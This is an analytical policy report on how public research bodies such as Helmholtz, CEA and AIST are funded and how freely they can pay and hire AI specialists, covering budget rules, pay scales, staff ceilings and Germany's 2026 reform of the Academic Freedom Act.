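For a subject like AI, the most serious objection to programme funding is delay. Preparing a five-year funding period took about three years, and preparing the next seven-year period takes longer. Helmholtz settled its programmes for 2021–2027 in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Centres could change their work within a programme, but a subject that needed a new programme would have had to wait until 2028.

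### The president's fund and AI

The association's president has a separate Initiative and Networking Fund for faster decisions. It grew from €25 million in 2005 to €85 million in 2014, about 3% of the centres' basic funding. The president proposes its priorities, and the centres, the Senate and the funders discuss them. Centres then compete for the money, and those that win it usually have to add at least half that amount from their own budgets.

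The fund's money comes from the centres' grants, and large centres usually pay in more than they win back. Small centres benefit more, especially when recruiting. The fund has paid for 180 groups led by young researchers. It has also paid for alliances with universities on new subjects, and these alliances could receive up to €5 million a year for five years. Outside experts assessed the fund very favourably in 2012, and the Wissenschaftsrat thought it did more than the centres' discretionary money to help Helmholtz respond to new subjects.

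AI benefited from this route. Helmholtz AI started in 2019, about a year after the scientific panels called for more AI expertise and two years before the new programmes began. It has a central unit at Helmholtz Munich and local units at five other centres, whose specialists help researchers in every field use machine learning. It grew out of the Helmholtz Incubator, an association-wide effort to build up data science. The strategic panels called the Incubator an important step.

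The Helmholtz Foundation Model Initiative followed in 2024, four years before a new programme could have begun. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. The initiative supports teams from several centres that train these models on scientific data such as climate records and medical scans.

The disadvantage is that project money from the fund is temporary. Some centre directors told the Wissenschaftsrat that they could not make projects permanent once this money ended. A centre that wants to keep its foundation-model team will probably need to include it in the programmes for 2028–2034, where it competes with established subjects for the same budget.

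## How far CEA and AIST are free to set pay

Ministries could refuse CEA's staff a pay concession in June 2026 even though those staff have private-law contracts. Leaving the civil service gives an employer only one of the four freedoms it needs to set pay:

- Freedom from civil-service status: it can offer someone a contract without holding a competition for a tenured post.
- Freedom from a fixed pay scale: it can pay one person more than another with the same diploma and experience.
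- Freedom from a cap on posts: it can hire as many people as it can afford.
- Freedom from a cap on the wage bill: it can decide how much of its budget to spend on salaries.

CEA does not have to employ its staff as civil servants, but it has little of the other three freedoms. AIST has more freedom, though its job advertisements suggest it uses it cautiously.

### A career that depends on a diploma

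CEA's pay scale is part of its company agreement and is more than 20 years old. It gives heavy weight to diplomas, especially to which engineering school an employee attended, and Hcéres found that this affects pay throughout a career. The scale is at least predictable for a nuclear engineer from a well-known school. It suits AI hiring less well, because a candidate's school may be a poor guide to how well they can test a model, and some good candidates did not attend an engineering school.

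CEA raised starting pay by 5.7% for managers and engineers and by 11% for other staff. It then had to give catch-up rises to existing employees with the same diplomas who had joined without experience, so that newcomers would not earn more than they did.

These catch-up rises show why an exception for one team can become expensive. If CEA set up a team of 20 AI specialists and paid each of them €50,000 a year more than the scale allows, the extra cost would be €1 million a year, less than 0.1% of the €1,321 million that CEA spent on civil labour in 2025. If all 2,117 of its civil staff working on digital technology got the same rise, it would cost about €106 million, or 8% of the civil wage bill. Most would probably get much less, but management has to expect them to claim a rise.

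Hcéres found that CEA had shortened its hiring process to less than three months. CEA still had trouble filling posts in computing, cybersecurity, AI and occupational medicine because its pay was too low. Occupational medicine has little in common with AI, so the problem seems to affect any field where other employers pay much more than CEA's scale allows.

CEA's management agrees that the pay scale needs a thorough revision. But staff would accept one only if the state provided extra money, presumably because a scale that gave less weight to diplomas would otherwise leave some employees worse off. Hcéres therefore addressed its recommendation for a modern scale to the state as well as to CEA. Eight months later, the ministries refused a much smaller request.

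### How ministries set the yearly rise

The supervising ministries decide each year how much CEA may raise the average pay of its existing staff. CEA then reports to an interministerial commission, which checks that it has kept to the limit. The limit was 1.9% a year for three years, according to a government reply to a deputy in the Assemblée nationale's *Salariés du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives*. This limit does not apply to the total wage bill, but the state also caps the number of posts, so CEA has little control over the total.

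CEA used the whole 1.9% for individual rises. When inflation rose in 2022, the ministries allowed a further 0.9 points from the start of the year and 3.1 points from July. Management and the unions could negotiate how to share this money but not the total. They agreed on a flat monthly rise of €155 before tax for managers and engineers and €170 for other staff. The government described the extra money as consistent with its announcements on civil-service pay. Although CEA's employees are not civil servants, their pay thus follows government policy for civil servants.

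The flat rise also gives a rough idea of what CEA pays. According to the same reply, it raised pay by an average of 4.4% for the lowest of three categories of managers and engineers, 3.1% for the middle and 2.4% for the highest. This implies monthly pay of about €3,500, €5,000 and €6,500, or €42,000, €60,000 and €78,000 over twelve months. Pay has risen somewhat since 2022, and these estimates may leave out bonuses.

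The government and the unions disagree about whether CEA's pay has kept up with prices. In 2022 the government said that average pay had risen much faster than inflation over the previous ten years. The CFDT union points out that the value of the pay point, which converts a position on the scale into euros, has not risen for 16 years, while prices have risen by 30% since 2010.

Both can be right, because the government looked at what employees received, including their individual rises, while the union looked at the value of a fixed position on the scale. If prices rise by 30% and the pay for a position stays the same, that pay buys about 23% less. Employees who move up the scale can more than make up for this loss, but new recruits have not yet moved up and depend on the improvements to starting pay and the flat rises. This may help explain why CEA finds it harder to attract some specialists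 than to keep the staff it has.

Holding down pay has also led to a strike. Staff at Bruyères-le-Châtel, a centre of CEA's military directorate, walked out on 19 June 2026, five days before the board meeting. CFDT called the strike unprecedented and warned that it could spread to other centres.

### Almost no room under the staff ceiling

The staff ceiling limits how many people CEA may employ, even if it has the money to employ more. In the 2026 budget bill, the annex *Projet annuel de performances* gives CEA 12,146 civil posts under the ceiling, seven fewer than in 2025, and 5,173 defence posts, 30 more.

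CEA left about 1.1% of its permitted posts unused in 2018, but less than 0.3% by 2023, which would be at most 36 posts under the current civil ceiling. Hcéres praised the better management but warned that the ceiling now limits CEA and could hold back its research with companies.

CEA had 12,013 permanent civil staff in 2025 and a civil ceiling of 12,153. The 12,013 excludes all fixed-term staff, some of whom count towards the ceiling, so the difference of 140 does not show how many posts were vacant.

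A fixed-term employee is exempt from the ceiling only if outside income covers the whole cost of employing them. If a European grant pays 90% and CEA's state grant pays the rest, the employee counts toward the ceiling. CEA has to check each case, which Hcéres found very burdensome. Even so, the 2026 bill projects that CEA will employ 3,383 people outside the ceiling, including 753 apprentices. Hcéres recommended that the state and CEA consider relaxing the rule.

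### Finding 20 posts for an AI team

If ministers asked CEA to set up a team of 20 people to test frontier AI models, staff growth alone would not fill it. CEA's 2026 budget allows its civil staff to grow by 0.04%, or about five posts.

CEA could take the posts from other teams. About 6% of its staff leave each year, which would free around 700 civil posts if the rate is the same on the civil side. The AI team would need 20 of these, or less than 3%. CEA could therefore create the team under the ceiling, but it could not replace 20 people who leave its battery, reactor or chip programmes. The directors of those programmes would probably object, and CEA's head would need firm support from ministers to overrule them.

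Another option is to hire all 20 on fixed-term contracts outside the ceiling. CEA's average labour cost per person is between €86,000 and €105,000 a year, depending on how many temporary staff the calculation includes. The team's labour would therefore cost about €2 million a year, all of it from outside income. A European grant or an AI developer might pay, but if a developer paid, the testers' jobs would depend on a company whose models they test. In either case the contracts would end, and the team could lose people just as they became good at the work.

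A mixed team might work better, with five permanent staff to preserve its methods and 15 people paid from outside funding. But those five posts would use up all the civil growth in CEA's 2026 budget, unless some came from other teams.

Posts would be easier to find on the defence side, where the ceiling is rising. The military directorate is also used to keeping secrets, but a team there would probably find it harder to publish its methods.

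Parliament could remove the shortage of posts by raising the ceiling by 20 in the next budget law. The pay scale would be harder to change, because it is part of a company agreement and CEA has five representative unions. A government that wanted such a team quickly would have to settle how much it could pay before announcing the posts.

### What AIST offers researchers

AIST writes its own pay rules, but the general law on agencies requires it to consider pay in the civil service and in private companies. Its seven-year plan must also include an estimate of staff costs. These controls are looser than those on CEA, though AIST's limited operating grant still restricts permanent hiring.

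AIST's permanent researchers receive a monthly salary, bonuses and regular rises, much as civil servants do. AIST's *Type C* and AIST's *Type D*, two recruitment pages, describe its fixed-term posts for researchers:

| | Externally funded post (Type C) | Performance-paid post (Type D) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly pay | From ¥6.8 million, including bonuses | From ¥7.2 million, with no separate bonus |
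| How AIST sets it | Usually a monthly salary, with more for experience | Ability, experience and a yearly decision on performance |
| Regular pay rises | None | None |
| Length | Up to five years, renewable if the project continues | Up to five years, normally with one possible reappointment |
| Route to a permanent post | No tenure review | A review for "outstanding research scientists" only |

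The starting figure for performance-paid posts is only ¥400,000 higher, or about 6%. Both figures are minimums, so an experienced specialist could earn much more. A 28-year-old in an externally funded post with a new doctorate has a base salary of ¥316,300 a month, or about ¥3.8 million a year. The advertised ¥6.8 million therefore probably assumes some experience or includes substantial allowances as well as bonuses.

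People in externally funded posts may work only on the project that pays for them. Like CEA's exempt contracts, these posts are therefore poorly suited to a team that has to respond to each new model. Performance-paid researchers are easier to move between projects. AIST could hire 20 of them at a starting salary of ¥7.2 million each for ¥144 million a year, about 0.1% of its spending in the year to March 2026. Even at three times that salary, the team would be a small part of AIST's budget.

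Japan's 2008 research law, as published by Japanese Law Translation, lets any research agency pay excellent researchers more than other staff, so AIST could pay an AI specialist well even without its designated status. Neither the law nor the status sets an amount.

It is hard to tell how often AIST uses this freedom, because it may agree on exceptional salaries privately. Neither recruitment page mentions a separate pay band for people of international standing. AIST offers its outstanding research scientists about ¥40 million in research money over their term. Over five years, that is about ¥8 million a year, more than the minimum salary for the post. AIST seems to attract strong candidates more with research money and the chance of a permanent job than with pay.

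### Pay at AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, so it has less legal independence than CEA or AIST. In its 2025 job advertisements, it nevertheless offered technical staff total packages of about £65,000 to £145,000. These combined an ordinary civil-service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which made up about half of the highest package.

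| Employer | Yearly pay before tax | Roughly in euros |
|---|---|---|
| AIST, performance-paid researcher | From ¥7.2 million | From €40,000 |
| CEA, managers and engineers | Averages by category, estimated for 2022 | €42,000 to €78,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 (2025) | €75,000 to €165,000 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, researchers in San Francisco | Often $300,000 or more, before shares (2025) | €260,000 or more |

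The comparison is rough because the years differ and San Francisco is expensive. It also leaves out pensions and job security, which are worth a good deal at CEA. But the differences are too large for these factors to explain fully. The British institute's lowest package is close to the estimated average for CEA's highest category of managers and engineers.

Freedom from civil-service status is neither necessary nor sufficient for competitive pay. The British government kept its AI experts in a ministry and gave them an allowance on top of the normal scale. CEA's staff have long been employed without civil-service status, but ministries still limit their pay. A government that wants to hire AI specialists could create an allowance like Britain's much faster than a new establishment, but a later minister could also withdraw it more easily.

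A public employer does not have to match the companies' pay to hire their staff. The British institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although its highest package is far below what such companies pay. Some people will accept less for work they consider important, or for access to models and information they could not get elsewhere. It is less clear how large a pay cut they will accept, and they are probably less willing to take one if they must start near the bottom of a scale based on diplomas.

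When French deputies questioned Anne-Isabelle Etienvre before her appointment as CEA's head, the rapporteur, Salvatore Castiglione, asked how CEA could offer careers and pay to rival the technology giants (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques*, 2025). Another deputy, Arnaud Saint-Martin, said that pride in public research counted for little against the salaries start-ups promised. In her reply to Saint-Martin, Etienvre spoke of simplifying internal procedures to protect scientific jobs and of rebuilding trust with the staff.

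### Whom the resignation rate leaves out

Only 1.2% of CEA's staff resigned in 2023. Hcéres called this remarkably low and linked it to CEA's careful attention to promotion, which partly makes up for low starting pay. The young researchers and engineers Hcéres interviewed were mostly very satisfied. Keeping staff helps a body that needs people to build up knowledge over many years. A team that tests AI models would also benefit from staff who remember how earlier tests went wrong.

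But a resignation rate covers only people who joined. If 100 good AI specialists considered working at CEA, 90 turned it down because of the pay, and the other ten joined and stayed, CEA would record no resignations among them. The people who join are also likely to be those who care least about money, so low pay can itself help keep the resignation rate low.

The 1.2% resignation rate is also an average over very different jobs. Many employees, such as specialists in nuclear warheads, have few other employers to choose from, so the rate could be much higher among AI specialists. If the 1.2% refers to CEA's 17,104 permanent staff, it means about 200 resignations a year. If 300 of those staff were AI specialists and a tenth of them resigned every year, they would account for only 30 of the 200.

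CEA's usual way of recruiting makes it easier to keep staff in some fields than to find them in others. Under a 2022 company agreement, it aims to fill 45% of its permanent vacancies with people under 30. This works well for specialisms that people learn mainly inside CEA, such as nuclear reactors. A team that tests frontier AI models also needs people who have recently helped to build them, and most of those people already work for the companies that pay the most.

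Other figures would show more clearly whether pay is too low: how many AI candidates refuse an offer from CEA, how long its AI posts stay empty, and how many of its AI specialists leave within five years. A government should ask for these figures before copying CEA's pay arrangements for an AI body.

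## Germany's ban on paying above federal rates, and the 2012 exemption

Most Helmholtz centres are private-law bodies, a legal form that leaves them free to pay an AI specialist a market salary. The federal government removes most of this freedom through a grant condition, the ban on better treatment (*Besserstellungsverbot*), which forbids recipients from treating their staff better than comparable federal employees. Of the four pay freedoms, the ban mainly removes freedom from a fixed pay scale.

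### A condition in the yearly budget law

The ban is in section 9(2) of the federal budget law for 2026. It applies to every body that receives basic funding from the federal government, and to bodies with only project grants if public grants cover more than half of their total spending. The federal government pays its own comparable employees under the TVöD agreement, so the TVöD scale is the benchmark.

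The ban is meant to protect public budgets, according to a government statement annexed to the *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Flexibilisierung* (2025), a bill from the Bundesrat, the chamber where the state governments vote. A grant should cover only what the recipient cannot pay for itself, so the recipient should not use up its own income on high salaries. Suppose an institute costs €10 million a year to run and earns €1 million from companies, so it needs a grant of €9 million. If it spends €200,000 of its earnings on higher salaries, it needs €9.2 million to do the same research. The ban therefore covers pay from an institute's own earnings as well as pay from the grant.

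This reasoning is weaker for a Helmholtz centre, because the governments' pact largely sets the growth of Helmholtz funding in advance. If a centre spent its earnings on salaries, it would probably do less research, and taxpayers would pay the same amount. Politicians have made similar objections for years. In a 2023 committee debate, recorded in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024), the CDU/CSU called the ban a requirement to treat staff worse, and the AfD argued that it saved taxpayers no money.

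### The 2012 Act and its section 4

The Academic Freedom Act (*Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz*) of December 2012 is mostly about money, and its full title refers to loosening budget rules for science institutions outside the universities. It originally covered a closed list of eleven entries, including Fraunhofer, the Max Planck Society, the member institutes of Helmholtz and Leibniz, and the German Research Foundation (DFG), which gives grants to researchers.

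The Act lets these institutions move money more freely between staff, running costs and investment. It also makes it easier for them to take shares in companies and manage their own building projects. In July 2026 their joint lobby asked for changes to the Act that would speed up spin-offs and building projects and widen the exceptions to the pay ban, according to its entry in the lobby register (Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, *Novellierung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz*, 2026).

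The first sentence of Section 4 allows an institution to pay its scientists more than comparable federal employees if the extra money comes "neither directly nor indirectly" from German public funds. The second extends this to other staff who make an essential contribution to planning, preparing, carrying out or evaluating research projects. The Bundesregierung explains in its notes to the 2026 reform bill that staff with general administrative or infrastructure tasks do not qualify.

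An engineer who designs tests of AI models would clearly qualify for the exemption, but someone who keeps the computing cluster running or protects the model weights from theft might not. A centre might be able to raise the engineer's pay while a security specialist on the same team stayed on the federal scale.

The Act sets no upper limit on the extra pay, but a funder can refuse a grant if an institute pays too far above the scale. Section 4 also applies only as far as the yearly budget law allows, so Parliament could narrow it in any budget.

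### Finding €60,000 for an AI scientist

Suppose that the scale gives an AI scientist €90,000 a year and a Helmholtz centre wants to pay €150,000. The first €90,000 can come from basic funding. The centre has to find the other €60,000 elsewhere:

| Source of the extra €60,000 | May the centre use it? |
|---|---|
| Basic funding from the federal government and the host state | No |
| Project grant from a German ministry | No |
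| DFG grant | No, since German governments finance the DFG |
| Federal grant that a company passes on to the centre | Probably not, since the money is indirectly public |
| Contract research for a company | Yes |
| Private donation | Yes |
| Grant from a foreign foundation | Yes |
| Income from the centre's private assets | Yes |
| EU grant | Under the 2026 reform, if the EU's own funding rules allow it |

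Even an allowed source may not have €60,000 to spare. A company contract that covers only the cost of the research leaves nothing for a higher salary, unless the company agrees to include it in the price. If contracts leave a surplus of 10%, the centre needs €600,000 in contracts a year for one scientist, or €12 million for a team of 20. Private assets that return 3% a year would have to be worth €2 million to provide the €60,000 for one scientist. As at CEA, a team that tests AI models would also have a conflict of interest if it took money from an AI developer.

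In its bill, the Bundesrat also pointed out that third-party money an institute spends on salaries is no longer available for research, and that public funders may have to fill the gap. Section 4 keeps public money out of the salaries but cannot prevent this indirect cost.

### Other routes to higher pay

A centre can appoint a scientist jointly with a university. The scientist becomes a professor, is paid on the professorial salary scale, and can negotiate bonuses for taking the post, for staying or for good performance. These bonuses are part of ordinary professorial pay, so they do not depend on private money. But the university has to run a full appointment procedure and the candidate needs a professor's record, so this route suits a department head much better than a young engineer who is good at finding flaws in AI models.

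Funders can also grant individual exceptions for compelling reasons. For project grants, the responsible federal ministry has made these decisions itself since 2024. According to the Bundesrat, an individual exception can allow extra pay from German public money, which section 4 never does. A minister who wanted an AI team might therefore find an exception more useful than the Act, but each case needs an application, and a later minister might decide differently.

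A collective agreement offers a third route. Since 2025, the budget law has exempted basic funding from the ban where a collective agreement provides otherwise. Most centres are not bound by such an agreement, so they cannot use this clause yet.

### Why hardly anyone uses section 4

The Joint Science Conference's monitoring report for 2025 found that the research organisations valued section 4 but had mostly not used it. In the passage Keller quotes, only Fraunhofer had used it, paying allowances from third-party funds to recruit or keep 180 senior staff. That is about one person for every 300 scientists at Fraunhofer, Max Planck, Helmholtz and Leibniz together.

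Keller takes this as a reason to doubt that institutes need more freedom over pay. They may already be able to recruit the people they want, or joint professorships may give their most senior scientists enough.

A shortage of suitable money could also explain it. Fraunhofer does a lot of contract research for companies, while the other three depend more heavily on public funds. By Keller's figures, the four organisations together have around €1.4 billion a year from non-public sources. That is enough for many large salaries, but it is unevenly spread, and most of it presumably already pays for particular projects.

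Institutes may also avoid section 4 because paying one scientist €60,000 more than a colleague in the same job might cause complaints that they have no money to settle. CEA had to give existing staff catch-up rises after it increased starting pay. A German centre could not use its basic funding for such rises.

The shortage of money seems the most likely main reason, because Fraunhofer, the only organisation that used section 4, has the closest ties to industry. But Fraunhofer also competes more directly with companies for managers, so it may have used section 4 because its need was greater. The 2026 reform will partly test this. If Helmholtz centres start to pay higher salaries once they can use EU grants, they probably lacked the money before; if they don't, Keller's doubts will look stronger.

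All 180 people were senior staff, so there is no sign yet that section 4 helps to hire young specialists.

### The 2026 reform

The reform mainly concerns non-profit institutes that depend on project grants and were not on the Act's list. Many of them work closely with small and medium-sized companies. If such an institute received most of its money from public grants and paid its directors above the scale without permission, it risked losing access to federal research programmes. The Bundesrat warned that this could threaten an institute's existence.

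In November 2023 a Bundestag committee rejected a CDU/CSU motion to add these institutes to the Act. The government of the time preferred to ease the budget law, because the Act was meant to help institutions compete internationally and came with special monitoring. The states proposed their own bill in July 2025, and a new government led by the CDU/CSU followed with a narrower one in March 2026.

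The Bundesrat wanted to extend section 4 to any non-profit research institute that depended substantially on federal funding. The Bundesregierung's bill covered only non-profit research institutes without basic federal funding. The Bundesregierung (2026) rejected the Bundesrat's wording because it would also have admitted permanently funded institutes that Parliament had left off the list.

The research committee held a hearing on 15 April 2026 and approved an amended bill on 23 September, with only the Left party against. bildungsklick's *Reform des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes gebilligt* reports that the changes allow EU grants to fund higher salaries where EU rules permit and expand the list of named bodies from 11 to 15. The four additions are the planned large research centres for astrophysics and chemistry, the Berlin Institute of Health, and the German Centre for Higher Education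 Research and Science Studies.

The Bundestag passed the reform the next day (Gräßle and Müller for the CDU/CSU, *Bundestag beschließt mehr Freiheit für die Forschung*, 2026). The Bundesrat approved it on 16 October 2026 (bildungsklick, *Künftig mehr Spielraum bei Gehältern in der Forschung*, 2026). It then needed only the federal president's signature and publication. Under the government's draft, it takes effect the day after publication. Baden-Württemberg's research minister, Petra Olschowski, told the Bundesrat that 150 institutes would benefit (onvista, *Forschungseinrichtungen dürfen Top-Forscher besser bezahlen*, 2026).

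Even with permanent federal funding, a new AI body would be exempt only if it joined Helmholtz or Leibniz, whose members the Act covers, or if Parliament added it to the list.

An AI body inside a ministry's own research agency would be outside the Act. Such agencies, which include the national metrology institute, do what Germany calls departmental research (*Ressortforschung*). On 2 May 2012 the federal cabinet decided to aim for similar freedoms for these agencies. This was a statement of intent and gave them no right to use section 4. The government mentioned the decision in its 2026 bill but left the agencies outside the Act.

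### The union's case for collective agreements

At the April hearing, Keller, speaking for the education union GEW, argued that Parliament should repeal section 4 and make the institutes sign collective agreements. Employers who think the public-sector scales are too low for senior staff could say so in pay talks. A collective agreement could then allow higher pay under the budget law, which would make both section 4 and the 2026 reform unnecessary.

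Keller's strongest point is that the ban sets an upper limit on pay but no lower one. Doctoral candidates often work full time for 65% of the TVöD rate, and some receive less. They also miss the agreement's regular rises for experience. Keller counts more than 20,000 of them at the four large organisations. In a survey of Max Planck doctoral candidates, 23.6% relied on outside financial support for their living costs.

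Keller also points out that a new federal law will require a cleaning company working for the research ministry to give its staff the conditions of a collective agreement, while institutes that receive billions in grants face no such requirement. GEW therefore wants the federal government and the states to fund only institutes bound by such agreements.

A collective agreement with a higher pay band for AI specialists could let a centre fund those salaries from its basic grant, because the clause in the budget law does not appear to require private money. But the agreement would take time to negotiate, other groups would probably ask for the same terms, and it could be as hard to change later as CEA's company agreement.

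### Short contracts

A public employer that cannot match private pay can offer job security instead, but German research institutes often do not. In 2024, 58.7% of the four organisations' scientific employees in the three main pay groups had fixed-term contracts, excluding doctoral candidates. In the lowest of these groups the share was 80.8%, and at Max Planck it was 95.8%. Keller calculated these figures from the governments' monitoring data.

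Many of the contracts are also short. In 2020, 47% of fixed-term contracts for scientists at institutes outside the universities lasted no more than a year, and 16% lasted less than six months. A specialist who accepts federal pay rates may have to look for another job soon after starting.

In 1976, only 15.7% of Max Planck's scientific staff had fixed-term contracts. The historian Ariane Leendertz, cited by Keller, found that managers first used these contracts to prevent an ageing staff from blocking posts. By about 2000 they also wanted the freedom to close departments and offer incoming directors as many empty posts as possible. The same freedom would help a centre start an AI department quickly, though the people it hired might also leave quickly.

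The cabinet has agreed to change the law on fixed-term contracts in science by introducing minimum contract lengths and raising the maximum period of fixed-term employment (Fieseler, *Neue Arbeitsbedingungen in der Wissenschaft*, 2026). The plans were still drawing criticism in November (Bundestag, *Kritik an Novelle zu Zeitverträgen in der Wissenschaft*, 2026). Minimum lengths would reduce the number of very short contracts, but they would not create permanent posts. A centre that wanted to keep its AI testers could already offer them permanent contracts, and it would not need section 4 or private money to do so.

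## State missions and open research at CEA and AIST

A public research establishment's work can change a great deal over the decades. CEA began in 1945 with nuclear energy alone and now also develops computer chips, solar cells and brain scanners. AIST still carries out its oldest task, the geological survey, alongside research on quantum computers.

CEA and AIST both do mission research and open research. Mission research is work the state needs for a particular task, such as keeping nuclear warheads reliable. In open research, scientists largely choose the topics and publish the results. Research for companies fits neither description well, because a company may want to keep the results to itself.

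### How CEA moved beyond nuclear energy

General de Gaulle was convinced France needed a national body for nuclear energy, and his government created CEA by an ordinance of 18 October 1945. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie became its high commissioner and Raoul Dautry its first administrator-general. In 1948 Joliot-Curie's team started Zoé, France's first research reactor, just outside Paris. According to CEA, a generation of French physicists, chemists and engineers trained on it.

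CEA's founders themselves first extended its work, into basic research. The *Rapport d'évaluation du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique* (2009), written for AERES, the agency that then evaluated French research bodies, explains that they thought nuclear technology needed excellent basic research behind it. This meant mainly physics and chemistry, but also biology, because radiation affects living things. The biology soon had medical uses, and by 1958 CEA's radioactive products were helping doctors to map the thyroid gland, which was the start of nuclear medicine in France.

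CEA moved into electronics by applying the skills its engineers had gained in nuclear work, which required varied and demanding technology. In 1967 it designed the first French integrated circuit in Grenoble. Its electronics laboratory there, Leti, became one of the best in the world and helped create many companies, including the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Two CEA researchers founded another, Soitec, in 1992. It makes silicon wafers with a built-in insulating layer that lets chips run faster or use less power.

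CEA also changed when a task ended. Once its nuclear materials business had grown into an industry, CEA moved it into Cogema. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996, and CEA's military directorate has since had to guarantee French warheads without tests. It does this with a giant laser, X-ray machines that it runs jointly with Britain, and supercomputers. The end of testing gave CEA a lasting need for expertise in large-scale computing.

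AERES reported in December 2009 that CEA's success in electronics had led the government to give it national responsibility for developing renewable energy and nanotechnology. CEA was already doing this work by then, but was still called the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique. A law of March 2010 added "et aux énergies alternatives" to its name.

CEA's own management initiated the most recent change, reviewing all its programmes in 2018 and 2019 and agreeing a new strategy with the state. Hcéres and CEA both list energy, digital technology and medicine among CEA's four fields, but Hcéres lists basic research as the fourth and CEA lists defence. Neither lists nuclear energy as a separate field. In January 2023 CEA stopped spelling out its initials in public, partly to get away from an image tied to its past.

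The state still gives CEA tasks that some public body has to do. When it merged its civil nuclear safety bodies in January 2025, CEA, rather than the new regulator, took over the service that supplies dosimeters, which measure a person's exposure to radiation.

### Secret and open work in one body

Hcéres did not evaluate the five centres of CEA's military directorate, or the work that the civil directorates do for it. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what CEA chooses to publish about the military side. CEA has reported, for example, that the military director approved a new warhead for submarine missiles in March 2024, after eleven years of work, and that it assembled the first of the production series that October. This suggests that the programme is reaching its milestones, but gives little information about its costs or problems.

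CEA's civil side is much easier to judge. Its scientists publish almost 5,000 papers a year, and 63% of them have a co-author abroad, the same share as for French science as a whole. CEA reports that 85% of its publications are free to read, compared with 67% for France, but Hcéres found that its software was not widely available as open source.

CEA's civil research had resources of €2,168 million in 2023, of which €911 million (42%) came from sources other than state grants to CEA. On average over 2019–2023, about half of this outside income came from industry and half from public funders such as the European Union. CEA signs 300 to 350 research contracts with companies each year and carries out 47% of all the research that companies commission from French public laboratories.

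Contract research also limits openness. CEA normally keeps the rights to inventions from joint work and licenses them. It holds more than 7,000 patent families, and the licence income covers the cost of managing them, which is just under €25 million a year. In a 2019 survey of about fifty industrial partners, 98% were satisfied with their relations with CEA. Start-ups, however, complained to Hcéres that negotiating a contract could take several months.

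The military and civil sides share skills in several fields:

- Three directorates, including the military one, have a common plan for the nuclear data that reactor simulations need.
- All four scientific directorates work together on high-performance computing and AI.
- All four also contribute to quantum computing, which occupies the equivalent of more than 200 full-time staff.
- CEA's programme for high-risk research, launched in 2024, is open to ideas with military applications.

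Some equipment remains mainly military. EXA1-HE, CEA's most powerful computer, was built to simulate nuclear weapons. It entered service in March 2024 and ranked 17th in the world that November. CEA developed it with the French computer company Eviden, so civil teams may benefit from the experience even if they never use the machine.

Tools built for a state mission can also be used in open research. CEA wrote the Cathare software to study nuclear reactor safety. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, CEA researchers used Cathare to model the leaks. With colleagues abroad, they estimated that 465,000 tonnes of methane had escaped, and published the result in *Nature*.

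Hcéres saw a particular advantage in CEA's ability to handle very sensitive subjects while keeping the strengths of academic research, for instance in cybersecurity. This is encouraging for combining secret and open work in one body, but the committee acknowledged that it had only a partial view of the exchanges between the two sides. It could see what the civil side gained from them, but could hardly check whether secrecy had kept useful results from civil researchers.

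### CEA's record in AI

Hcéres named five fields in which CEA should defend a leading position: nuclear energy, microelectronics, brain imaging, basic physics, and high-performance computing and simulation. AI was not among them. CEA's share of French scientific papers gives a similar picture:

| Subject | CEA's share of French papers, 2018–2022 | Specialist institute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 30–36% | – |
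| Particle and nuclear physics | 14% | – |
| Microelectronics | About 7% | – |
| Systems and communications engineering | 5.0% | Inria: 4.9% |
| Computer science and information systems | 1.9% | Inria: 13.2% |
| Health and biology | 1.5% | Inserm: 17.2% |

Inria publishes about seven times as much computer science as CEA, even though CEA has more than 2,000 civil staff in digital technology. Many of them work on chips and sensors, and about half of CEA's patent applications concern digital technology. Paper counts therefore understate CEA's work in digital technology as a whole, and they also omit secret research. But software researchers normally do publish, so the low count suggests that CEA may be weak in software. CEA's papers in mathematics and computer science also receive fewer citations than the world average.

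Hcéres reached a similar conclusion from its interviews. Leti excels in microelectronics, while CEA's software institute, List, does good work but does not lead the field in France. Digital research remained split between groups with different partners and funding sources. A cross-cutting "digital mission" that CEA started in 2021 had helped, but CEA still did not properly manage digital research across the whole organisation.

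CEA's strength in chips is mostly in embedded AI, which runs inside a device such as a camera or a car. Its NeuroCorgi chip saves energy by keeping memory and computation close together, which shortens the distance data travels. In tests on five computer-vision tasks, CEA found that NeuroCorgi used a ninth of the energy of the best existing chip and a thousandth of that of a small Nvidia computer. With few exceptions, CEA does not design high-performance computing chips or work on the smallest transistors, both of which the largest frontier AI models depend on.

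There is also some evidence that CEA is skilled with language models. The French defence procurement agency ran a contest called EvalLLM, in which teams had to extract specific information from texts with very little training data. Intelligence services often face this problem because they cannot collect millions of secret documents to train a model on. CEA beat five other teams, some of them from private companies, by further training a small language model on the real data and on artificial examples made from it. The result shows that CEA can adapt a model to a narrow need of the state, but it is little evidence that CEA can test the most capable models.

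The state has confirmed this division of labour with Inria by giving CEA the national programme agency that coordinates research on digital components and infrastructure, and Inria the one for software and algorithms. According to the national audit court's *Les agences de programmes* (Cour des comptes, 2025), the seven programme agencies planned to employ the equivalent of 75 full-time staff in 2025, with more than two thirds at Inria's agency and fewer than 25 across the other six.

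CEA and Inria have not worked together closely. Only one of Inria's 230 research teams, on brain imaging data, was joint with CEA. Hcéres recommended that the heads of the two bodies talk regularly and advised CEA to stop treating microelectronics and software as one subject. If a French government wanted a public body to examine frontier models, it would find much of the software expertise at Inria and the experience with secrets and large computers at CEA.

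Hcéres also found CEA cautious about generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. CEA had begun a trial in late 2023, but mainly to see how such tools could help its support staff. The committee worried that scientists with long experience of supercomputing and older kinds of AI might underestimate generative AI. It urged CEA to bring in outside experts without delay to study how the technology could change its research.

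Security requirements make it harder for CEA to catch up. Much of the newest software runs on American companies' cloud services, which CEA often cannot use because France wants to keep control of its data. CEA may therefore have less everyday experience with the newest AI tools than an ordinary company.

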